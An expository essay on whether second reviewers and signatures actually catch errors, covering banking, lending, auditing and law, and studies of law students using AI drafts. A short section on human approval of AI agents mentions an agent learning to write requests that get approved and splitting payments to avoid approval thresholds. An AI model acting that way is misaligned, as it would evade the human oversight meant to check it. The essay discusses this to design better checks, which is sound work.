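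In a wire room, the checker may be a colleague at the next desk with the authority to approve the amount. In lending, it is often someone from another department who has no sales targets. Banks require a second approval only for some decisions. At the Swiss banks that Brown and colleagues studied, the requirement depended on the loan officer's rank and how much the bank stood to lose if the client failed to pay.

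The rule has two aims, catching mistakes and deterring fraud. To catch mistakes, the checker has to look properly at each payment. Deterrence can work even if the checker is a little careless, because a maker who wants to steal has to fool or recruit the checker and may decide not to risk it. But if the two collude, the rule gives no protection against theft, however careful the checker is.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

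Suppose a piece of work contains 20 errors and each of two reviewers finds 60% of them. The first finds 12 and misses 8. If the second is as likely to find those 8 as any other errors, they find 4.8 of them on average, leaving 3.2.

But as the spreadsheet experiments showed, people tend to miss the same difficult errors. If the second reviewer finds only 20% of the 8 errors the first missed, that is 1.6 errors, and 6.4 remain. The second reviewer could still find 60% of all the errors, by catching 10.4 of the 12 that the first had already found. A firm that measured each reviewer separately would think it had two equally good reviewers, and wouldn't notice that the second was adding very little.

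Reviewers may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking. The last two rows of the table cover the case where sharing the job lowers both reviewers' detection rates but they still find errors independently.

| | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer at 60% | 12 | – | 8 |
| Two independent reviewers at 60% | 12 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| The second finds 20% of what the first missed | 12 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
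| Both drop to 45% | 9 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Both drop to 37% | 7.4 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

If both drop to about 37%, the firm pays two people to do no better than one person working alone.

### Less effort when two people share a check

People tend to try less hard in a group, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this on 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant. An automated system reported the state of one reaction chamber after another and proposed what to do. To check the system, participants had to click two readings within a few seconds, while also doing mental arithmetic and changing the coolant.

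Some participants worked alone. Others were told that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same reports and that only the team's performance would count. Each person saw 144 reports in about 48 minutes, and the automated system never made a mistake.

| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
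| Two partners combined | 125 | 87% |

People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer reports than people working alone, and the gap grew during the session. The pairs' lead over people working alone was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. But the experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit. Two people who each checked 78% of the reports independently would have covered about 95%, so the partners seem to have lost roughly half of the possible gain.

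Cymek later ran two experiments in which the automated system did sometimes fail. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than individuals. But when partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

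A bank could use this by telling checkers that it will measure each of them separately. To do that, it would need some payments with known errors, which it could plant as researchers do, as long as it made sure none of them went out.

Evidence from real workplaces is also discouraging. A 2020 review of medication double checks, summarized in Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, found insufficient evidence that they reduce errors or harm more than a single check does. The same article describes a 2023 review of two-person checks outside healthcare, which found only nine quantitative studies and no evidence that two people detect more errors than one. Most of the studies were small and used students, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

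Talking to a partner can help people catch some kinds of error. In *Why are four eyes better than two?* (Nihei, Terashima and colleagues, 2002), students proofread ten pages containing 20 planted mistakes. Half were *surface errors*, such as a missing letter, and half were *contextual errors*, such as "nurse" where the passage required "doctor". Sixteen students worked alone, and 16 pairs each shared a copy and discussed what they found.

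| | One person | A pair | Two independent people (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors found, out of 10 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Contextual errors found, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total, out of 20 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10.5 |

Nihei and colleagues argue that discussion made the pairs better than two separate readers. The last column, which applies the arithmetic above to the single readers' results, supports this for surface errors but not for contextual ones. The column is probably too optimistic about separate readers, because real readers aren't fully independent. Even so, pairs look like a poor choice for checking whether a passage makes sense. They also took 28 minutes, compared with 18 for one person, which is about three times as much working time once both members are counted.

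### Comparing by eye or typing it again

How the second person checks may matter more than whether there is one. In *visual checking*, the checker compares the data on the screen with the original document by eye. In *double entry*, someone types the data again from the original, and software highlights any difference between the two versions.

Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Check It*, planted errors in a spreadsheet of 680 entries and asked 38 students to find and correct them. Students who used double entry left an average of 0.47 errors, and those who used visual checking left 12.42. Students who watched the screen while someone else read the original aloud left 1.14. The abstract reports that visual checking left 14 times as many errors, but the averages give about 26 times as many as double entry and 11 times as many as reading aloud. Only 7 students used reading aloud,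 and its advantage over visual checking was not statistically significant.

*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment, with 412 students, which confirmed that double entry is the most accurate method, although it is slower than the alternatives. Reading aloud with a partner, which had looked better in earlier results, was often much less accurate than reading aloud alone.

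Students' mistakes with double entry came from making the two versions match each other instead of the original. Sometimes they put a new error into data that had been correct. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the differences.

To use double entry for payments, a bank would have the checker type the account number and amount from the customer's request without seeing what the maker typed. If the two entries differed, the software would hold the payment and a third employee would check them against the request. This is more work than clicking "approve", but the checker can't finish without reading the request.

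Double entry is good at catching copying errors. It doesn't help if the request is forged or if both employees misunderstand it in the same way, because their entries will match.

### Second approval in lending

Deciding whether to make a loan takes more judgment than checking an account number. Banks often pay loan officers partly for how much they lend, which gives them a reason to overlook problems. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied what happened when a large European bank required a risk manager to approve its riskier mortgages.

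The bank's software sorted applications by the borrower's credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The bank rejected the worst applications outright, and loan officers could approve the safer ones themselves. A risk manager made the final decision on the riskier ones, which were 11% of about 76,000 applications. The risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans failed. They never spoke to the borrowers, but they saw the documents and could question the loan officer.

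In one example, a risk manager refused a loan for an old house that clearly needed work, because nobody had budgeted for the repairs and the buyers couldn't afford them. The loan officer could have seen the same problem, but had a reason not to look for it.

Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because the risk managers saw riskier applications. Berg instead used a rule change in May 2009, when the bank began requiring a risk manager's approval for some kinds of loan that officers had previously approved alone. The odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% for those loans, relative to loans whose rules had not changed. Berg also compared loans just on either side of the cutoff. Those just inside the safer group had a default rate of 4.36%, and Berg estimates that a risk manager's involvement lowered the rate by 2.8 percentage points.

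A risk manager could cut the default rate to zero by refusing every loan, so a lower default rate isn't enough to show that requiring approval was worthwhile. Suppose 100 applications would lead to 5 defaults if the bank accepted them all. The risk managers accepted about 80%, and if the default rate among those 80 loans is halved to 2.5%, they produce 2 defaults. The other 3 must come from the 20 refused applications, a default rate of 15%, or 7.5% a year. The profit margin was about 1% a year, so Berg concludes that the refused loans would very probably have lost money.

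This calculation attributes the whole improvement to refusals, but some of it may have come from loan officers preparing better applications because they knew someone would review them. In slides from 2014, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the official who used to argue against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely blocked a candidate, but the prospect of his argument discouraged people from proposing weak candidates.

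The results from the six Swiss banks are less encouraging. Brown and colleagues studied 10,568 credit ratings that loan officers had proposed for small businesses, on a scale from 1 to 8. Of these, 77% needed a credit officer's approval. The loan officers answered seven questions about matters such as the quality of the firm's management. They could also override the software's rating if they gave a reason.

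When their ratings needed approval, loan officers proposed higher ones, a difference equivalent to raising about one rating in five by a notch. The credit officers reversed only about one in eight of the added notches. They were more likely to reverse an override, which was easy to see, and hardly ever reversed the effect of generous answers to the seven questions. More experienced loan officers relied more on generous answers and less on overrides, apparently because they had learned which changes would be approved.

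The second approval didn't make the ratings more accurate either. The loan officers knew the firms, while the credit officers worked from a file. At the two banks with data on defaults, firms that the loan officers had rated more generously were less likely to default, but the credit officers' corrections had no clear relation to default.

Other differences between the banks could explain part of the inflation, because three of the banks required approval for nearly every rating and two for almost none. At the one bank with many ratings that required approval and many that didn't, the effect was smaller, and it was not statistically significant after Brown and colleagues controlled for the loan officers' experience.

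The two studies also measured different things. Berg looked at whether approved loans failed, while Brown and colleagues looked at whether corrections made a rating more accurate. The type of lending probably matters too. A mortgage file contains an income statement and a valuation that the risk manager can question. Judging a small firm's prospects depends much more on the loan officer's impressions, which the credit officer can't easily check.

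Loan officers can also try to avoid the second person. Berg could see when they changed an application's details after first entering them, which sometimes moved the application into the group that needed no approval. Allowing for this reduced the estimated benefit of the risk managers from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

Companies use the four-eyes rule to prevent corruption, and Siemens emphasized it after its bribery scandal. Experiments on whether the rule reduces bribery give mixed results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people to decide together whether to offer a bribe in a laboratory game. Deciding together made no difference when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schickora, in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that the rule increased corruption. A second person is unlikely to deter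 bribery much if both people stand to gain from the bribe.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, three people approved a payment at Citibank that was more than 100 times the intended amount. The bank was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring. It also sent them the rest of what Revlon owed, about $900 million of Citibank's own money, although most of the loan was not due for another three years.

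Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) traces the mistake to the bank's loan software, Flexcube. To carry out the restructuring, staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They were supposed to send the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash" account, so that only the interest would leave the bank.

According to the trial court's 2021 findings, Citibank's manual told staff to direct three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund", to the wash account, but they set only "principal". Citibank required three people to approve the payment, a "six-eye" version of the rule, but all three misunderstood the software in the same way.

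| | What they had in front of them | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, a contractor in India | The payment screen | Setting the "principal" field would keep the principal in the bank |
| Checker, a second contractor in India | The maker's entries | The same |
| Approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware | The checker's request, with a note that the principal was set to "wash" | The same |

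The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank. But the warning didn't include the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the checker clicked "yes". Staff discovered the mistake the next day.

Nobody was obviously loafing. The manager noticed the principal and commented on it, but was confirming what the checker had written. If each of the three independently had a 60% chance of catching an ordinary typing error, together they would miss only about 6% of such errors. That calculation doesn't apply to a misunderstanding all three shared. Their chance of catching this error was close to zero, and adding a fourth person with the same belief would not have improved it.

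Double entry would probably have failed too, because the second person would have filled in the same single field. Someone who looked up the procedure in the manual, instead of relying on memory, could have found the mistake. The simplest check would have been to compare the total about to leave the bank with the intended $7.8 million. That comparison works even if nobody understands the three fields, because it tests only the result.

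Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. The trial court ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022. According to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, more than two years after the payment.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Companies can apply the four-eyes rule to an *AI agent*, a system that takes actions such as sending payments or changing files, by requiring a person to approve its actions first. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and an employee has to approve each payment. Whether the employee's approval is a real check depends mainly on three conditions.

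The employee needs information besides the agent's summary. If the screen shows only that summary, such as "Pay Acme $12,400 for the March invoice", the employee is in the same position as the Citibank manager reading the checker's note. They need the original invoice and a record of Acme's bank details that the agent can't edit. They also need to see what the action will do, including the total that will leave the account, because the agent's description will repeat any misunderstanding the agent has.

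The employee should also make a first judgment before seeing the agent's answer. Reviewers rarely do this, even where the rules require it. Human Reliability describes a 2021 study of a children's hospital in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks on medicines, but only 1% of doses received a truly independent check. An approval screen with the agent's proposal already filled in has the same problem. For large payments, the company could have the employee first type the amount and account number from the invoice, then use software to compare them with the agent's entries. A second AI model could also make some comparisons, though it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

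Finally, the employee needs the power to refuse. Nearly every approval screen has a "reject" button, but an employee whose manager complains about late payments may not feel free to use it. Berg's risk managers could refuse because containing bad loans was their job, and their pay didn't depend on how much the bank lent. The person who approves an agent's actions is often the one who assigned the task and wants it finished. It would be better if someone accountable for losses approved the actions, and if no action went ahead without that person's response.

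Deterrence is harder to carry over to AI agents. A loan officer may drop a weak application to avoid a refusal, but an agent will hold back a weak request only if its training or instructions lead it to. If developers reward an agent when people approve its requests, it could learn to write requests that get approved, much as the experienced Swiss loan officers learned which answers went unchallenged.

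Even an employee with all three advantages needs enough time. At three minutes each, 200 approvals take ten hours. At ten seconds each, they take about half an hour, but nobody can compare an invoice, a bank record and a payment that quickly. Like Berg's bank, the company could instead require approval only for the riskier actions, such as large payments or new suppliers. It should apply the cutoff to the actual payment and to records outside the agent's control, and add up related payments so that the agent can't avoid approval by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

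## Signing off on other people's work

Approving a payment releases the money. A professional who signs a court filing or an audit opinion releases the work and also makes a formal statement about it, often after doing only a small part of it. A court or regulator can penalize a signer who had no basis for the statement.

### What the signer certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign and file a document in a US federal court certify that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe the legal arguments have a basis in law and the factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will. They also certify that they are not filing it to harass anyone or cause delay.

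Rule 11 doesn't list what the lawyer has to read. Someone who takes on a case the day before a deadline can reasonably do less than someone who has had it for months. But in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the signer has a personal duty to make sure the paper is sound and can't delegate that duty, even to a trusted colleague. Since a 1993 amendment, the signer's firm has normally shared the liability.

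Supervisors have duties even when they sign nothing. Rule 5.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, requires a firm's managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the professional rules. Rule 5.3 requires similar efforts for help from non-lawyers, such as paralegals and outside vendors. Supervisors who learn of a violation in time to limit the damage, and do nothing, are responsible for it themselves. The association's Formal Opinion 512 applies both rules to AI.

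Under AS 1201, the engagement partner remains responsible for the whole audit. The international equivalent, ISA 220, requires the partner to review the documentation of significant matters and judgments, and to read the financial statements and the audit report before dating the report.

Under AS 1220, audits of US public companies also need an *engagement quality review*. A partner or someone equally qualified from outside the audit team examines the team's main judgments, questions the engagement partner and reads the documents behind those judgments. Anyone who led the same client's audit in either of the previous two years is normally ineligible. The firm can't release its opinion until the reviewer approves.

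| Who | What they vouch for | What they must have read |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who signs a filing (Rule 11) | The filing has a basis in fact and law | Whatever a reasonable inquiry requires |
| Supervising lawyer (Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3) | Reasonable efforts to keep others within the rules | No particular document |
| Engagement partner (AS 1201, ISA 220) | The team has enough evidence for its opinion | Documentation of significant matters, the accounts and the audit report |
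| Engagement quality reviewer (AS 1220) | They know of no significant deficiency, after a careful review | Documentation of the main judgments, the accounts and the audit report |

Lawyers, auditors and bankers don't have to read everything they sign off on. An audit partner can properly sign an opinion that depends on hundreds of workpapers reviewed only by a senior or manager.

### Whether a named signature improves the work

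Regulators have hoped that people will check more carefully if their name is on the result. Several countries began requiring audit partners to sign audit reports or be named in them, which let researchers compare audits from before and after the change.

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so these studies use substitutes. A common one is *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting entries instead of cash, and the abnormal portion is what a statistical model can't explain. Large abnormal accruals may mean that managers are manipulating profits and the auditor is letting them.

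The most encouraging result comes from Britain, where Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year in which partners had to sign audit reports personally. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold, which companies sometimes reach by adjusting their figures. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, which express a reservation about the accounts, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with companies in the US and other European countries also generally pointed to better audits in Britain.

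A similar requirement seems to have made little difference in the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partner signatures. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, found no substantial change on several measures, using British companies as the comparison. They calculated that their tests would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

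The US chose a weaker rule. The partner still signs the audit report in the firm's name, but since January 31, 2017, the firm has had to name the partner in a form on the PCAOB's website within 35 days after the report first appears in a filing. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the rule's first year.

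Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, doubted that the rule caused the improvement, because audits might have been getting better anyway. They used *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change at companies that a rule newly affects and subtracts the change at other companies. If a quality score rises by 5 points at companies under the new rule and by 4 points at the others, the rule's estimated effect is 1 point.

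The study used two main comparison groups: companies whose shareholders could already learn the partner's name at the annual meeting, and companies that had received their audit reports just before the rule took effect. Several measures improved in a simple before-and-after comparison, but after subtracting the change in the comparison groups, eight of the nine measures showed no statistically significant effect. The exception was that companies became quicker to report bad news relative to good news. Fees rose about 4% relative to the first group, with no clear difference from the second.

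| Rule | Comparison | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|
| UK, personal signature | Earlier years, plus US and European companies | Better |
| Netherlands, personal signature | Earlier years, plus British companies | No substantial change |
| US, name on a form | Earlier year only | Better |
| US, name on a form | Earlier year, plus two groups of US companies | Mostly no clear change |

One explanation for the British and American results is that signing your own name may have a psychological effect that being named on a form does not. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that US auditors already faced more lawsuits and stricter oversight, so naming partners may have added little pressure. The Dutch result counts against the idea that a personal signature is enough, since partners there had to sign too. Timing may also matter, because the British rule took effect in 2009, during the financial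 crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Comparing Britain with other countries removes only the part of the crisis's effect that they shared.

A signature may help a little in some places, but the evidence for a large or dependable improvement is weak. These studies also cover professionals who already had a lot to lose from a bad audit. Naming a responsible person might do more where nobody was clearly responsible before.

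### Signing without checking

A signature has little value if the signer hasn't done the work it stands for. Auditors use the term *premature sign-off* for marking a test as complete without finishing it. In surveys going back to the 1970s, auditors have admitted to doing this, often because of tight time budgets. A later reviewer who sees the initials and date may have no reason to suspect a problem unless they open the evidence or redo part of the test.

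Mortgage companies did something similar before 2010. To take a borrower's home through the courts, a lender often had to file an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Someone who did nothing else for 21 eight-hour days would have about one minute for each document. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this practice and other abuses.

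The records are even more precise in a case about debt collection. Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued people over unpaid debts in large numbers. The federal judge, McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, described how the firm prepared its complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit:

1. The creditor sent the debtor's details and balance to the firm electronically.
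2. Staff checked that nothing was missing, and software checked for problems such as a bankruptcy or a debtor who had died.
3. The firm mailed a letter and waited 35 days for a response.
4. Other non-lawyers checked the data again, including whether it was too late to sue, and generated a one-page complaint from a template.
5. A lawyer looked at the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If they matched and there were no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good". This added his electronic signature and sent the complaint on for filing.

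The lawyer reviewed 300 to 400 complaints on an average day, and sometimes as many as 1,000. On October 20, 2011, he reviewed 673 and approved 663, including one that sought about $8,100 from a man named Daniel Bock. Computer records show that Bock's file was open for four seconds, enough time to read 16 words at a typical speed of 240 words a minute.

Bock sued the firm under a law that bars debt collectors from misleading people. The firm replied that such cases were simple and its system was adequate for them. McNulty didn't object to the automation, but ruled that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry into the claims. He didn't set a minimum review time, but found that a four-second scan was not reasonable review.

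The firm appealed. In 2016 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the review was adequate (Rendell, 2016, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*). A recent Supreme Court decision had clarified what kind of harm a person must suffer to sue in federal court, and the lower court had to consider whether Bock had suffered such harm. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that he had and restored the judgment, with the statutory maximum of $1,000 in damages. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017) noted that it was still unsettled how much lawyer involvement is enough.

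The case was part of a pattern. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, took action against the same firm, which had filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. The agency found that lawyers there generally spent less than a few minutes on a case before suing, and sometimes less than 30 seconds.

More time would not have caught every error, because the lawyer was comparing the complaint with the same data the software had used to fill it in. If the creditor had sent the wrong balance, both screens would have shown the same wrong balance. Nobody at the firm had seen Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement transferring the debt to the company that was suing him.

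### What gets past every reviewer

Regulators inspect some audits after the partner has signed, which gives a rough idea of what all the earlier reviews missed. In the US, the main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the results for the six largest firms by year of inspection.

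| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four audit firms had a combined fault rate of 8% in 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected that year.

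A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64, and inspectors did not find that Deloitte had given an incorrect opinion in any of them. In one, the team had tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue. Neither the engagement partner nor the engagement quality reviewer got this fixed before the firm issued its opinion.

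These percentages also aren't estimates for all audits, because inspectors don't choose most of the audits they review at random. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, they picked 48 for their risk, 12 at random and 4 to examine particular topics. All three deficient audits were among the 48, so the overall rate at Deloitte may be lower than 5%. But inspectors read only part of each file, which could make the true rate higher. They found no deficiencies in the 12 random audits, but a sample that small is only enough to conclude that the rate is below about 22%.

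The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) covers 116 inspected audits. The FRC rated 79% of them as good or needing only limited improvements, including 83% of those by the six largest firms and 46% of those by other firms. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten the year before.

The FRC also selects audits largely by risk, but this time it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms. It found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. Risk-based selection may therefore distort the results less than expected. But with only 103 inspections at those firms, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

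The US improvement is harder to interpret. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is skeptical. It calculates that such a large fall in the Big Four's combined rate would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The government had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget since the previous round of reports. The article suggests that the firms may have persuaded the board to drop some findings, but admits this is speculation.

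The published figures can't show which explanation is right. Inspectors are reviewers too, and the share of deficiencies they catch is unknown, so the number of reported deficiencies can fall because audits improved or because inspectors found or reported fewer problems. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

British firms have looked into why their own reviews failed. Common causes in the FRC's summary include senior reviewers getting involved too late to challenge the work effectively and teams relying too much on the previous year's audit. A partner who first sees a problem the day before the deadline can still refuse to sign, but raising it a month earlier would have been much easier.

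### How rubber-stamping shows up in records

*Rubber-stamping* means approving work without a check that could have changed the decision. It often leaves traces, which electronic records make easier to find. Suppose a company has an AI system write 1,200-word memos, each citing eight sources, and an employee must approve each one before anyone uses it. The system logs when the employee opens the memo, which sources they open, what they change and when they approve it.

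| Sign in the log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The employee approves a memo in 40 seconds, though reading it takes about 5 minutes | They read it earlier, or on paper |
| They never open the cited sources | They already know them well |
| They approve nearly everything | The memos are good, or an earlier check removed the bad ones |
| They make no changes and leave no notes | They discussed the problems with a colleague |
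| They approve 30 memos just before a deadline | They reviewed them during the week and approved them together |

The time an employee takes to approve a memo is usually the strongest evidence of whether they checked it, because nobody can check a memo properly in less time than it takes to read. A long approval time doesn't show that they checked it, though, since the memo may have been open for 20 minutes while they were at lunch. It also helps to compare approval times for short and long memos. If an employee spends 40 seconds on every memo, whether it has 300 words or 3,000, they probably aren't reading the long ones.

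A high approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks. The lawyer in Bock's case approved 98.5% of the complaints that day, but staff and software had already removed many unsuitable claims, so even a careful lawyer might have approved most of the rest. Suppose 2% of the AI system's memos contain a serious error, and an employee catches every one. They would still approve 100 memos in a row about 13% of the time (0.98^100), but 300 in a row only about 0.2% of the time. If the error rate were 0.1%, even 300 approvals in a row would be likely.

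Some review notes may be missing from a file because the preparer and reviewer discussed them in person. *Audit roles and the review process* (Ater, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 215 auditors, found that most preparers and reviewers preferred to discuss review notes face to face. That explanation is less likely when the preparer is an AI system, because requests for changes normally leave a record in the chat.

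The company can use these signs to decide where to look, then have someone independent recheck some of the approved memos. It could also plant a few memos with known errors, as a bank could with payments. If the employee takes 40 seconds to approve a memo that cites a source saying the opposite of what the memo claims, the innocent explanations become much harder to believe. The company shouldn't turn the signs into targets, because an employee who knows that the software flags any review under five minutes can leave the memo open for six.

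### When only the signer is accountable

A junior who prepares careless work can lose a promotion, a job or a license. Junior lawyers must follow the professional rules even when they act on a partner's instructions, and a junior auditor's name goes on the workpaper. So when a partner signs, someone else has usually had a reason to get the work right.

A company can stop using an AI system, and the developer can retrain it, but neither step punishes the system as losing a license punishes a lawyer. A contract with the vendor might cover some of the losses from an error, but the people who sign and supervise the work remain professionally responsible for it. Courts have already penalized lawyers for filing citations that AI invented.

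This makes the signer's check more important without making the signer better at checking. The Dutch and American studies give little reason to expect that adding a person's name to AI output will improve it much. The name mainly determines who takes the blame if the signer has no time to read the work or no access to the evidence.

A firm could restore some of the missing accountability by making a junior responsible for each AI draft. The junior would check the sources, correct the draft and sign as its preparer, and the partner would then review it as usual. Each might rely on the other to catch errors, as people often do when they check the same work, so the firm should record what each examined.

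As with payment approvals, the firm has to limit how much it asks one person to sign. If each memo takes 20 minutes to read and check, someone who reviews for six hours a day can handle only 18.

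## How lawyers perform when they work from AI drafts

A lawyer who signs an AI-assisted filing is responsible for any errors in it. Researchers have run several randomized trials of AI on legal tasks. They graded the finished work, so the results also show some of the errors users missed. Almost all the participants were law students.

### Legal tasks with and without AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI tool. Vincent AI, a legal research product, uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), meaning it searches a legal database and then has a language model write an answer from the documents it found. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, planned its answer before writing it but had no legal database to search.

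Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, describes the design of the study, in which 127 law students at Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a memo or analyzing a complaint. (*Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives the number of students as 137.) Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool, arranged at random. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

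The time and quality figures below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which reported on an early version of the paper. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from Vincent's developer, vLex, quotes the number of *hallucinations*, or made-up statements and sources, in the work students handed in.

| | No AI | Vincent | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
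| Better overall quality, on four of the six tasks | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Each column covers about 254 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare in all three groups. vLex advertised that its tool hallucinated less than people do, but the difference between 3 and 4 is too small to show that. Even the gap between 11 with o1-preview and 4 without AI could be chance, since a gap that large would appear about 12% of the time if o1-preview had no effect on hallucinations.

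The students missed all of these hallucinations when they checked their own work, but the totals don't give a detection rate because they leave out the hallucinations the students caught. The students who used o1-preview left 11 in their work, so they caught half if the model gave them 22 and only one if it gave them 12.

The grades should worry a reviewer more, because AI mostly improved how the work read (its clarity, organization and professionalism), while the evidence that it improved accuracy was mixed. Accuracy did improve with o1-preview on a task that involved a single document.

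The students saved time even after whatever checking they did, which bears on Yuvaraj's argument that checking uses up most of the time AI saves. But they didn't have to answer to a client or judge, and a lawyer who does might check for longer.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported less encouraging results from an earlier trial, in which 60 students did legal tasks in 2023 with or without GPT-4. The AI made them much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The findings changed a good deal within two years as the models improved, and o1-preview is now an old model as well.

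### Relying on AI, then working without it

Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, studied whether people who rely on AI early in a project understand the law less well later. Schwarcz was one of the researchers. About 100 upper-level students at Minnesota did four tasks in a row, with time limits listed in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*:

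1. Write a memo combining five legal sources into a statement of the rule (75 minutes). Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half used no AI.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources (10 minutes).
3. Write a memo applying the rule to a client's problem, without AI (60 minutes).
4. Revise the second memo with Gemini (20 minutes). Everyone used AI for this.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved students' first memos by 50% to 70%. The researchers had expected the students who used AI to struggle without it, but those students also wrote better second memos after losing access. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said this advantage disappeared after allowing for the quality of the first memo. The students apparently wrote better second memos because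 they had understood the law better.

This is good news for review, since people who understand the law are better able to check a draft. But the researchers had told the AI group to compare Gemini's answer with the sources and ask follow-up questions, which busy lawyers may not do. There were also only five sources, and the students already had them, so nobody had to notice that an important case was missing.

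In the final task, students with weak memos improved them, while those with strong memos tended to make them worse. Schwarcz speculates that the students were tired after nearly three hours and deferred too much to Gemini, which made small wording changes that blurred the memos' meaning. Writers can easily overlook such changes because they know what they meant to say.

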